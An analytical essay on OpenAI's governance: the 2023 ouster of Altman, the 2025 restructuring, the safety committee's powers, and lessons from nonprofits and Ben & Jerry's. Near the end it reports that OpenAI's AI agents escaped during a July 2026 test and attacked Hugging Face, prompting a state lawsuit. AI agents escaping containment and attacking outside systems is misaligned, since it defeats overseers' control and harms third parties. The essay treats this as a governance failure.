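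Nadella was uneasy about the arrangement as well. In a 2022 email he complained that Microsoft would lose $4 billion the next year and wrote that it made "no sense" to spend so much without "control of destiny". In early 2023 he texted Altman that "sooner is best" for offering paid subscriptions to ChatGPT. Musk's lawyers presented this as evidence that Nadella pushed OpenAI to make money. Altman could have ignored the advice, but Microsoft ran OpenAI's servers.

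ChatGPT made OpenAI a mass-market business, with more than 300 million weekly users by the end of 2024. Fried and Reiter cite a Wall Street Journal report that the board learned of ChatGPT's release only afterward, so the directors could not have delayed it.

### Why the directors dismissed Altman

By November 2023 the nonprofit had six directors. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, who chaired the board. The other three were Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University; Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive; and Tasha McCauley, a management scientist at the RAND Corporation. These three needed one more vote to remove Altman, and Sutskever voted with them.

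Sutskever testified that he and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had talked "for a long time" about removing Altman (The Star, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026). He wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it only to the three outside directors because he thought Altman would otherwise find a way to make their discussions disappear, according to Marketing AI Institute.

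Toner gave similar reasons in her testimony, citing "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026). Murati testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another "completely the opposite" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Altman denied trying to deceive the board and blamed "misunderstandings" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*, 2026).

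At least one of the accusations concerned safety. In his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about a colleague's opinion of the company's deployment safety board, which reviewed new models before release. In a deposition before the trial, Sutskever said he had relied on Murati's account and never asked the colleague. He did not know whether the model in question, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through the review. He still thought secondhand information could be useful, but said it should lead to further investigation.

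### Five days in November

At noon on Friday, 17 November, the directors dismissed Altman on a video call. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. They appointed Murati as interim chief executive, and Brockman resigned. Microsoft had only a few minutes' warning.

The directors appear to have been within their rights. Their duty was to the nonprofit's mission, and Fried and Reiter find no duty that would have stopped the directors from harming investors to serve that mission. Investors had agreed to this when they signed the paperwork.

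Over the weekend, Microsoft, the investment firm Thrive Capital and OpenAI's own executives pressed the directors to bring Altman back. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told them it could not be their duty to let the company die. A director, whom Sutskever later identified in testimony as Toner, replied that destroying it could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he was sure these were not among them.

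There was also talk of a merger with Anthropic. In *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*, Drew reports Sutskever's testimony that Anthropic initially expressed "excitement" about it. Sutskever also recalled that the other OpenAI directors supported the merger, but another former director publicly disputed this. The merger did not happen, though it would have come close to fulfilling the promise in OpenAI's Charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and help it instead.

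On Sunday the directors refused to reinstate Altman and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft responded by announcing that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there, and assured OpenAI's employees they could have jobs too.

On Monday about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati and Sutskever both signed it. The threat was believable because Microsoft had offered to hire the staff and already had the computers they would need. If they had gone, the directors would have been left in control of a company with about 70 employees, whose main supplier now employed the rest.

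Employees also had a lot of money at stake, because they had been expecting to sell some of their shares to outside investors. After Altman's dismissal, investors began to withdraw from such sales and considered valuing the shares at zero. Thrive completed its purchase of employees' shares in February 2024 at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Shares worth $1 million at the earlier valuation were now worth about $2.8 million, but they might have been worth nothing if the company had collapsed.

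The directors gave in on 22 November, and Altman returned as chief executive. D'Angelo was the only director who stayed, and two new ones joined him. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings. Nadella testified that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 possible directors and vetoed at least two, though he described their input as suggestions. California Insider reported that Musk's lawyer pressed Altman at the trial on whether he had made Nadella's approval of the new board a condition of returning.

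### The later review and the end of the Superalignment team

The new board, which had taken office as part of the deal for Altman's return, hired the law firm WilmerHale to review his dismissal. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of the findings, but not the full report, and Altman rejoined the board. The firm concluded that the old directors had acted within their authority, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances.

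In July 2023, four months before the crisis, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. This amount was fixed, so it would become a smaller share of the total as the company acquired more computing power, falling below 7% if the total tripled.

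In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that its computing budget had never come close to the promised 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. Sutskever left that month (Metz, 2024, *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*), and OpenAI disbanded the team soon afterwards. He testified two years later that the team had been doing OpenAI's most important work "for the long term". The board had the authority to make the company keep its promise, but there is no public sign that it tried.

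### Amoral drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" in 2017 for the tendency of listed companies to give up their social aims under pressure from the market. Suppose a company's shares trade at only $100 because it spends money to avoid polluting a river. A bidder who plans to pollute offers $110. A shareholder with 1,000 of the company's billion shares would gain $10,000 by selling, and refusing would almost certainly not save the river, so even shareholders who care about the river are likely to sell. Directors who expect such a bid may pollute first to keep control. They may also wrongly believe that the law requires them to maximize the share price.

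Hart and Zingales thought founders could resist this drift by taking power away from stockholders, for example by giving it to a board like a charitable foundation's. OpenAI had such a board. Nobody could buy the company without the directors' consent, and the directors knew they had no duty to maximize profit. Under the original theory, OpenAI should have been fairly safe from this drift.

The Harvard chapter attributes the nonprofit's loss of control to "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who own large stakes and also provide something the company cannot replace. An ordinary stockholder who dislikes a decision can only sell or complain, but OpenAI's researchers could stop the research and Microsoft could cut off the computing power. OpenAI had given both groups stakes because, like most startups, it didn't have enough cash to pay them fully. Although it had protected itself from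 stockholders, those stakes gave the people it depended on most a reason to seek profit.

This theory fits the years before the crisis well. OpenAI started selling products because it needed capital, although no investor had the votes to force it to. The theory is harder to apply to the staff letter, because nobody knows why 700 people signed it, and the chapter presents its explanation as speculation. Some may have signed out of loyalty to Altman, or because they thought the mission needed OpenAI to survive. Sutskever signed to keep the company from being destroyed. He testified that he had not been worried about losing his shares, which were worth about $7 billion by the time of the trial.

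Each employee was also in much the same position as the stockholder with 1,000 shares. One signature would hardly change the outcome, but anyone who stayed while the others left might have ended up with no colleagues and worthless shares. Some who agreed with the board may therefore have signed anyway. Their reasons made little difference to the directors, since the company would have lost its staff either way.

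### Was the structure to blame?

OpenAI's directors used a board's greatest power, dismissing the chief executive, but could not make the dismissal last a week. This is good evidence that formal control means little when the staff and the main supplier can leave together. But several people who took part thought the directors had simply handled the dismissal badly.

Nadella called the dismissal "amateur city" and said nobody explained to him what Altman had been less than candid about. Sutskever testified that the directors had rushed because they were inexperienced, and that they had received poor legal advice. The directors might have done better if they had prepared Microsoft, shown the staff some of the evidence and found a successor the staff would accept. Murati signed the letter even though she had supplied many of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo.

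No one can know whether better preparation would have been enough. Microsoft would still have had the servers and the money to hire all of OpenAI's staff. A board that has to persuade its staff and largest investor before it acts is much less independent than it appeared in OpenAI's legal documents.

Fried and Reiter argue instead that OpenAI's "mission guardians", their term for people who can override investors for the sake of a mission, did too much. In their view, the directors nearly wiped out the investors and probably made OpenAI less safe, because Altman stayed while Sutskever and Murati eventually left to start competing companies. They doubt the crisis would have happened if people with money at risk had chosen the directors. That is probably true, but such directors would also have been less likely to give up profit for safety. The investors also recovered quickly, since Thrive's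 purchase in February nearly tripled the company's earlier valuation.

The dismissal may not have been mainly about safety. The board's announcement, Toner's testimony and WilmerHale's findings all concern honesty and trust. Fried and Reiter think the directors were worried at least in part about Altman's haste in selling products, but allow that "perhaps they just did not like him". If safety was a minor reason, the crisis is a weaker test of whether a nonprofit can hold back a dangerous model, because no particular release was at stake. The staff might have supported the directors if they had been trying to stop a clearly dangerous model.

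But honesty and safety are hard to separate here. A board relies on its chief executive to tell it which models are ready and what the tests found. Sutskever testified that executives without correct information cannot reach "any grand goal", which in his view included safe AGI. If the directors believed Altman was misleading them, they had reason to doubt that they could oversee safety.

### Giving up control for capital

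In December 2024, OpenAI's new board proposed giving up most of the power that the previous board had tried to use. OpenAI wrote that investors providing this much capital needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". Under the proposal, its for-profit company would become a public benefit corporation with no cap on profits. The nonprofit would own a large stake but no longer control the company, and it would hire staff to run charitable projects in health care, education and science.

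Irpan had asked in 2020 whether the cap might rise to 1,000 times, and OpenAI now planned to abolish it. Fried and Reiter report that the Japanese investor SoftBank had made new funding conditional on this. OpenAI also complained that the old structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission, a restriction it had presented as an advantage in 2019.

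The plan needed approval from the attorneys general of Delaware and California. After talks with them, OpenAI agreed in May 2025 to leave the nonprofit in control.

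## What did OpenAI's 2025 restructuring leave of the nonprofit's control?

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints every director of the for-profit company, and one of its committees can stop a release on safety grounds. The Foundation gave up its right to all profits above the investors' cap in exchange for a 26% stake. It has more legal power to stop a dangerous model than Anthropic's trustees. But nearly all of its directors also sit on the company's board, and its safety committee isn't publicly known to have blocked a release.

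### The plan to end nonprofit control

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, saw "red flags" in the December 2024 plan to confine the nonprofit to charitable work. He worried that a well-funded nonprofit would give the company too much freedom to become a "normal company", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024).

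The plan would also have deprived the public of its legal representative. A state's attorney general supervises charities on the public's behalf. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Her power over charities reached the company only through the nonprofit. If the nonprofit had become an ordinary minority stockholder, only stockholders could have acted against the company if it grossly neglected its mission, as the campaign group Not For Private Gain pointed out in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

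Jennings began a review in October 2024 and worked with Rob Bonta, California's attorney general. OpenAI gave up this part of the plan in May 2025.

OpenAI still had to remove its cap on profits. Altman told employees that the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies" (OpenAI (2025)). But if many companies share the profits, few investors will earn enough to reach a generous cap. SoftBank had made its investment conditional on removing the cap, so at least one investor thought the cap might matter.

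### The October 2025 terms

Both attorneys general agreed in October 2025 not to object, in return for written commitments. The main changes were:

| | Before | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Controls the whole company | Only a minority stockholder's rights | Appoints all directors and can block actions on safety grounds |
| Safety decisions | Mission comes first | Directors balance mission and profit | Directors consider only the mission |
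| Other decisions | Mission comes first | Directors balance mission and profit | Directors balance mission and profit |
| Nonprofit's financial interest | About 2%, plus all profits above the cap | A stake reportedly worth about $30 billion | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant |
| Cap on investors' returns | Yes | No | No |

The Foundation's power to appoint directors comes from a special class of shares, Class N. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell itself or create other shares that vote on directors. But the Foundation's board may give up the Class N shares, according to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control.

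The company's other stockholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. When the deal closed, Microsoft held about 27% of the company, and employees and other investors held 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. If every share carries one vote, removing a director against the Foundation's wishes would take the votes of Microsoft and of more than four-fifths of the shares held by employees and other investors. Stockholders could therefore remove a director for being too cautious, but the Foundation would choose the replacement.

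The nonprofit also lost its right to govern AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology used to exclude AGI, so the nonprofit could have kept AGI off the market. Not For Private Gain calls this "a poignant loss", because the founders had created the for-profit company to pay for that control.

### What the Foundation gained and lost financially

OpenAI hasn't disclosed its final profit caps, so it's hard to say whether the nonprofit got a fair price. Suppose the caps limited investors and employees to $1 trillion in total. If OpenAI eventually paid out $5 trillion, the nonprofit would have received about $4 trillion under the old terms, but its 26% stake would bring it only $1.3 trillion, not counting the warrant. If OpenAI paid out $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received very little under the old terms, but would now get $260 billion. Under these assumptions, the nonprofit does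 better under the new terms if OpenAI pays out less than about $1.35 trillion.

Critics who expect AI to become enormously valuable therefore think the Foundation lost a great deal. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, the blogger thezvi compares the deal to a mugging in which the victim persuades the mugger to take only half the money.

The new stake also gives the Foundation more to lose from a delay. If a delay cut the company's value by $100 billion, the Foundation's shares would lose up to $26 billion. Under the old terms, the nonprofit had little direct financial interest in the company's value until investors reached their caps. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) announced that the Foundation would first commit $25 billion to health and to protecting society from AI's risks. Intending the money for good causes may not make it any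 easier to give up, as with the pledges of Anthropic's founders.

The warrant gives the Foundation extra shares if the company's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this rewards speed. A three-month delay would hardly affect a share price in 2040, unless it caused OpenAI to lose its place among the leading labs.

### The rule for safety decisions

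On safety and security, the directors of OpenAI's company may consider only the mission, not profit. If Alder, the invented lab whose delay would cost $4 billion, had this rule in its certificate, its directors could not consider that cost. Because OpenAI's Foundation is a stockholder, the rule also bars OpenAI's directors from considering the value of the Foundation's shares.

The rule covers everything the Safety and Security Committee decides, so the committee can bring a dispute under the rule by taking it up. The rule does not explicitly cover other choices that may affect safety, such as what OpenAI lobbies for.

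The rule excludes stockholders' profit as a reason, but a director could still argue for a quick release on the basis of the mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Altman told employees in May 2025 that the best way to do this was to make OpenAI's services available to everyone, and that this might eventually take trillions of dollars. A director who agrees could support an early release because it spreads the benefits of AI, or because it helps pay for computers that will spread them further.

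OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement. People care about this partly because, if the mission were still to build AI that "safely" benefits humanity, a director who wanted to release a model early would at least have to claim that the release was safe. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Jesse Fried, who thinks the change is "not that consequential" because the attorneys general still require the Foundation to focus on safety.

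Gioino dates the removal of "safely" from OpenAI's mission to the restructuring, but OpenAI wrote in 2024 that it had already rephrased the mission without that word in 2019, when it planned to pursue it mainly by trying to build "safe AGI". The company must also publish its Charter, which has a section on long-term safety and the promise to help a rival that is close to AGI. Not For Private Gain notes that this promise isn't in the company's certificate, so it isn't legally binding. Fried is probably right that the missing word matters less than the formal rule on safety decisions, but restoring "safely" would make that rule harder to argue around.

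### How the committee could stop a release

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can demand extra safeguards or halt a release that executives want, even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, can attend every meeting of the company's board but cannot vote. He receives the information its directors regularly get, and anything more they receive about safety.

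A contract gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety. So the committee could order the delay directly, whereas Anthropic's trustees would first have to get directors to replace the chief executive.

If the executives released the model anyway, the Foundation could try to enforce the contract or replace the company's directors, and the new directors could dismiss Altman. If the Foundation's own board sided with the executives, Bonta could argue that its members had breached their duty to the mission. The Foundation has agreed to let a San Francisco court settle disputes under its agreement with Bonta, but a court case would take time, and the model might already be on sale.

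Outsiders can't check exactly which actions need the committee's approval. Not For Private Gain reports that a September 2024 document, which OpenAI hasn't published, apparently describes the committee's powers. The Foundation's board could presumably change the committee's membership. It has to notify the attorney general before any material change to the committee's authority, but the agreement doesn't let him veto the change.

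### Who sits on the two boards

In June 2026, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, all but Kolter, also sat on the company's board. These seven, who included Altman, would have to supervise themselves. They owe different duties in each role, and the attorneys general require them to take yearly training on the difference.

In September 2024 OpenAI made the committee an independent board committee with four members: Kolter; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony (SD Times' *OpenAI announces changes to its safety and security practices*). All but Kolter also sat on the company's board in June 2026. The committee looks at ordinary harms as well as catastrophes, and Kolter told the Associated Press that it covers "the entire spectrum of safety" (interview carried by UNB).

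Paul Christiano, one of the original trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, joined the Foundation's board and the committee in September 2026. He is the only member known mainly for research on keeping advanced AI under control. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of permanently losing control of AI at about 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level.

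OpenAI promised Delaware and California that within a year, by late October 2026, a second director would serve only on the Foundation's board. Christiano would satisfy Delaware's version if he has stayed off the company's board. California's version refers to a "current" director, which seems to mean someone already on the Foundation's board in October 2025.

### Has the committee used its power?

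The committee reviewed the safety of OpenAI's o1 model before its release in 2024. Two years later, OpenAI paused some training and delayed parts of its work on Astra, which would have been a natural time for the committee to step in. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains these decisions by citing the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, and does not mention the committee.

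The committee may have acted in private. It may also be effective without ever using its power, if executives who expect a refusal delay a model before anyone orders them to. Outsiders can't distinguish either case from a committee that accepts whatever the executives propose. OpenAI could clear this up by publishing what the committee reviewed and which safeguards it required.

Some employees take the committee seriously as an overseer. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, they addressed their protest partly to the committee (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*).

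### *Musk v. OpenAI*

As a donor who had given $38 million, Elon Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's original mission. He claimed that Altman and Greg Brockman had breached a charitable trust, meaning a duty to use his donation for its intended purpose. He also claimed that they had unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped.

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-person jury in Oakland took about two hours to reject Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI. The jurors decided only that he had sued too late. The time limit was three years (Fortune, 2026), and he had sued in 2024, four years after his last contribution (Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*). The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

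Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. Judge Gonzalez Rogers suggested an appeal would be difficult, because the timing was a question of fact and she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot".

The verdict therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. The jury also did not rule on Microsoft's role or on OpenAI's defense that Musk had himself acted improperly by hiring away its staff for a rival (Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*). The case shows how hard it is for a donor to stop a gradual change, because the early steps provide little evidence of betrayal and the deadline to sue may pass before the change is obvious.

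### An enforceable duty or friendly directors?

Jennings said the terms would give safety and security "primacy", and promised to hold OpenAI to its responsibilities. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. Weissman overlooks the nonprofit directors' dismissal of Altman in November 2023, although their failure to keep him out also supports his point.

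Fried told Gioino that Altman selected the current board. Fried also thinks the directors have too much power, and that the new terms constrain them little more than the old ones did in 2023. Both criticisms can be true, because the directors could do a great deal to stop the company, but the current ones may have little wish to.

Two members of the committee don't seem to have been chosen to please management. D'Angelo voted to dismiss Altman in 2023 and kept his seat, and Christiano has publicly said that OpenAI is not on track. But they are only two members of a larger board, and OpenAI has never had to publish how they vote.

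The attorneys general are more independent of Altman than his directors are, though California also has a lot to lose if OpenAI struggles. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the state attracted $366 billion of venture capital for the industry in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and this helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. OpenAI's agreement with Bonta commits the company to keeping its headquarters in California.

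Bonta sued the Foundation and the company anyway on 16 November 2026. OpenAI's AI agents had escaped during a test in July and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. He wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that Bonta was singling it out for a problem every major lab has identified.

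The suit is good evidence that an attorney general will go to court over safety, but weaker evidence that the 2025 terms work. Bonta brought it under laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance, which he could also use against a lab with no nonprofit. The agents attacked during testing, so the power to halt releases would not have stopped them. But the committee also oversees how OpenAI develops its models, including testing, and neither its oversight nor the new safety rule prevented the attack.

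The terms may not last. OpenAI has yet to list its shares, although Fortune expected the Musk verdict to clear the way for a listing. Fried predicts that OpenAI may ask the attorneys general to change the agreement if its structure keeps investors from paying a reasonable price. "Sam Altman seems to be quite effective at getting what he wants," he said. OpenAI made a similar argument about raising money when it removed the profit cap. California's agreement can end only if both sides consent in writing, so OpenAI would need Bonta or his successor to agree.

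## What do other mission-driven organisations show?

OpenAI and Anthropic have short histories, but economists have compared nonprofit and for-profit nursing homes and hospitals for decades. Nonprofit nursing homes provide somewhat better care on average, probably because their managers gain less from cutting corners. This gives the labs' claim about governance some support, although today's labs, unlike charities that run nursing homes, have stockholders. Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, had a profit-seeking owner and independent directors who guarded its mission, and the two sides ended up in court.

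### Why a bar on profit can make a promise believable

Companies with owners have more reason than nonprofits to keep their costs down. In 1980 the legal scholar Henry Hansmann argued that people still buy from nonprofits because buyers sometimes can't check what a seller is giving them. A donor who pays for famine relief abroad can't see whether the food arrives. A woman who pays for her father's nursing care sees him for a few hours a week, and a contract wouldn't help her much because she could rarely prove that the home had broken it.

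Hansmann called this problem contract failure. The people who run a nonprofit can't pay themselves its surplus, so they gain less by skimping, and their promise of good care is easier to believe. *Roles of Public, Private, and Nonprofit Enterprise in Human Services* calls the nonprofit form a "crude but effective consumer protection device".

Some scholars doubt that nonprofit status is an effective safeguard. *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* argues that contract failure explains what donors want from a nonprofit but not what customers want. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) finds that nonprofits aren't generally more trustworthy than for-profit firms, and that it is a mistake to compare what nonprofit and for-profit managers would gain by cheating. A manager with little to gain might still cheat if he was unlikely to be caught.

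In 2001 the economists Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer turned Hansmann's idea into a model. An entrepreneur chooses whether to found a nonprofit or a company, and sells a service at a fixed price. He then decides whether to cut costs in a way that lowers quality. Buyers may notice the lower quality but can't prove it in court. The head of a nonprofit can't take the savings as cash, but he can spend them on a nicer office or longer holidays, which he values less.

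Suppose a nursing home could save $2,000 a year per resident by employing fewer nurses at night. For whoever runs the home, the trouble of arranging this would be as bad as losing $1,500, and the care would be worth $4,000 less to the resident's family. An owner who keeps the whole $2,000 comes out $500 ahead, so he makes the cut. If the head of a nonprofit would take the savings as perks, and values $2,000 of perks at $1,000, he would come out $500 behind, so he keeps the nurses.

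Families expect this and pay the for-profit home $4,000 less. Whether the entrepreneur is better off founding a nonprofit then depends on how profitable the business is:

| Surplus per resident if care is good | What a for-profit owner gets | What the head of a nonprofit gets |
|---|---|---|
| $4,000 | $500 | $2,000 |
| $7,000 | $3,500 | $3,500 |
| $10,000 | $6,500 | $5,000 |

In a modestly profitable business, the higher price that customers will pay a nonprofit more than makes up for the founder having to take the surplus as perks. In a very profitable one, the founder gives up too much by not being able to take the surplus as cash. OpenAI's history fits this rather well, since its founders chose the nonprofit form when they expected no profits for years and removed the cap on returns when the possible profits had become enormous. The model also assumes that a founder can't win customers'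 trust as a nonprofit and later convert to a for-profit to collect the profits.

### Nursing homes and hospitals

In 2009 Vikram Comondore and colleagues published a review in the medical journal BMJ of 82 studies comparing nonprofit and for-profit nursing homes. In 40 of the studies, all statistically significant differences favored the nonprofits, and in three they all favored the for-profit homes. The rest had mixed results. When the researchers pooled the results, nonprofit homes had about 11% more or better-qualified staff, and their residents had about 9% lower odds of pressure sores. Nonprofits also appeared to use physical restraints less and to have fewer violations found by inspectors, but these differences could have been due to chance.

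These are averages with a lot of variation around them. Most of the studies compared existing homes, so some of the difference may arise because nonprofits attract healthier residents, or richer ones whose families complain more effectively.

Atul Gupta and colleagues dealt with this problem better in a study of American nursing homes bought by private equity firms, using Medicare records from 2000 to 2017. These firms typically borrow to buy a company and try to sell it at a profit within a few years. Because patients tend to choose a home nearby, the researchers used the distance to the nearest private equity home to separate the effect of ownership from differences between patients. Going to one of these homes raised a short-stay patient's chance of dying during the stay or in the 90 days after it by about 11%. Nurse staffing also fell after the purchases.

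Most American nursing homes are for-profit, so this study mainly compares stronger profit incentives with weaker ones. That makes it more relevant to AI labs than a comparison with charities would be, because the labs also differ in how hard their owners can press for profit.

The evidence on hospitals is less clear. Gabriel Picone, Shin-Yi Chou and Frank Sloan found in 2002 that after hospitals became for-profit, staffing fell, profits rose and more patients died in the first year or two. The decline in quality was much smaller after that. But in 2014 Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha compared 237 hospitals that had become for-profit between 2003 and 2010 with 631 similar hospitals that had not. Profit margins improved by 2.2 percentage points at the converted hospitals and 0.4 at the others. The change in death rates did not differ between the two groups.

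The second study is larger and more recent, so it is hard to claim that conversion usually harms patients. The results may differ because Medicare began publishing some hospitals' death rates in 2007. A profit-seeking hospital has less to gain from lowering quality when the public can see it.

### How much of this carries over to AI labs?

Part of an AI lab's quality is hidden from its customers, who can see whether a model writes good code but not whether the lab skipped a month of tests for dangerous behavior. Contract failure is therefore a reason to want the people who decide on those tests to gain little from skipping them.

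But in a nursing home, the person who suffers from bad care is the customer or her father. Suppose the missing night nurses endangered the home's neighbors instead. Families wouldn't pay $4,000 more to prevent that. With a surplus of $4,000, a for-profit owner would get $4,500 and the head of a nonprofit still only $2,000. The nonprofit would still keep its nurses, so the neighbors would be safer, but no founder would choose to run a nonprofit for the money. Businesses may pay more for a model that protects their own data, as Amodei argues, but they have much less reason to pay for one that protects strangers from a cyberattack.

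The labs also pay out profits. A PBC can distribute as much as it likes to stockholders, so the owner of a nursing home organized as a PBC would gain the same $500 from cutting the night staff. Anthropic's trustees are more like the head of a nonprofit because they have no stake in the company, but the founders who run it have very large stakes. OpenAI's Foundation is a nonprofit, but others own most of the company it oversees. The research on nonprofits is a better argument for the OpenAI of 2015 than for either lab today.

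The hardest difference to get around is capital, which OpenAI could not raise enough of as a nonprofit. A charity can borrow to build one nursing home and wait years before building another, but a lab that grew so slowly would not stay at the frontier. Glaeser and Shleifer mention another solution for when buyers can't judge quality, which is to have an outsider certify it, as the Gemological Institute of America does for diamonds. The institute is itself a nonprofit, so it has little to gain from overrating sellers' diamonds. Independent testers could do something similar for AI models and would need far less capital than a lab.

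### Ben & Jerry's

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's in 1978 and used it to support progressive causes. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an unusual division of power. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finances and operations. An independent board was responsible for the social mission and could block uses of the brand name that it reasonably considered inconsistent with the brand's integrity. Nine of the eleven directors chose their colleagues and successors, and Unilever had no right to dismiss them.

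This arrangement lasted about twenty years without an open fight. The board says it persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont.

In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied Palestinian territories. It would not renew the license of Avi Zinger, who made and sold its ice cream in Israel, when it expired at the end of 2022. Israeli law forbids companies to refuse customers because of where they live, so Zinger could hardly stop selling in the territories while continuing to sell in Israel. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added a promise that the company would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". Ben & Jerry's board publicly objected.

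At least six American states told their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities, and Zinger sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled with him by giving him the rights to the Israeli business, including the brand's Hebrew name. He can now sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories indefinitely. The directors sued Unilever and settled that December, then sued again in 2024 over blocked donations and statements about Gaza.

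Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company in December 2025. Magnum introduced a nine-year limit on directors' terms and applied it to those already serving, which removed the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct.

The former directors are challenging these changes in court. In August 2026, a judge dismissed major parts of their lawsuit but let several claims about control and money continue (Claims Journal, *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism*, 2026). Ben & Jerry's named three new directors days later. Cohen says the company added them improperly, while a spokesperson says the appointments follow the merger agreement (Wells-Spackman, *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, 2026).

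The company's charitable foundation also joined the lawsuit, saying that Magnum had stopped its funding. Magnum replied that it was committed to funding the foundation (Marrow, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*). The foundation says it will close by the end of 2026. Meanwhile, the brand's sales grew 9% in the first nine months of the year, according to *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner* (Brady, 2026). Cohen and Greenfield have explored making the company employee-owned, but Magnum says it is not for sale (Mint, *Ben & Jerry's founders explore deal to separate ice cream brand from Magnum*).

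### Can mission guardians do too much?

Most critics of mission guardians expect them to give in to investors. Fried and Reiter think they may also go too far, because investors can't replace them and nothing rewards them for serving the mission well. This can lead to what they call "double trouble", in which investors lose money and the guardians achieve the opposite of what they wanted. They cite Ben & Jerry's in 2021 and OpenAI in 2023 as examples. They therefore see an advantage in Anthropic's 2023 failsafe, which they call a "kill switch" for stockholders, though they accept that it weakens the trustees' power to protect the public.

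Fried and Reiter found only three companies with guardians of this kind, and the third, Anthropic, has had no such crisis. They leave out Patagonia because it has no outside investors, and the drugmaker Novo Nordisk because the aims of the foundation that controls it rarely conflict with profit. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (2025) groups both companies with OpenAI and Anthropic, and says such enterprises thrive in many industries. Fried and Reiter's narrower group is the fairer comparison for a dispute over a dangerous model. But two failures, one after twenty quiet years, can't show how often guardians fail.

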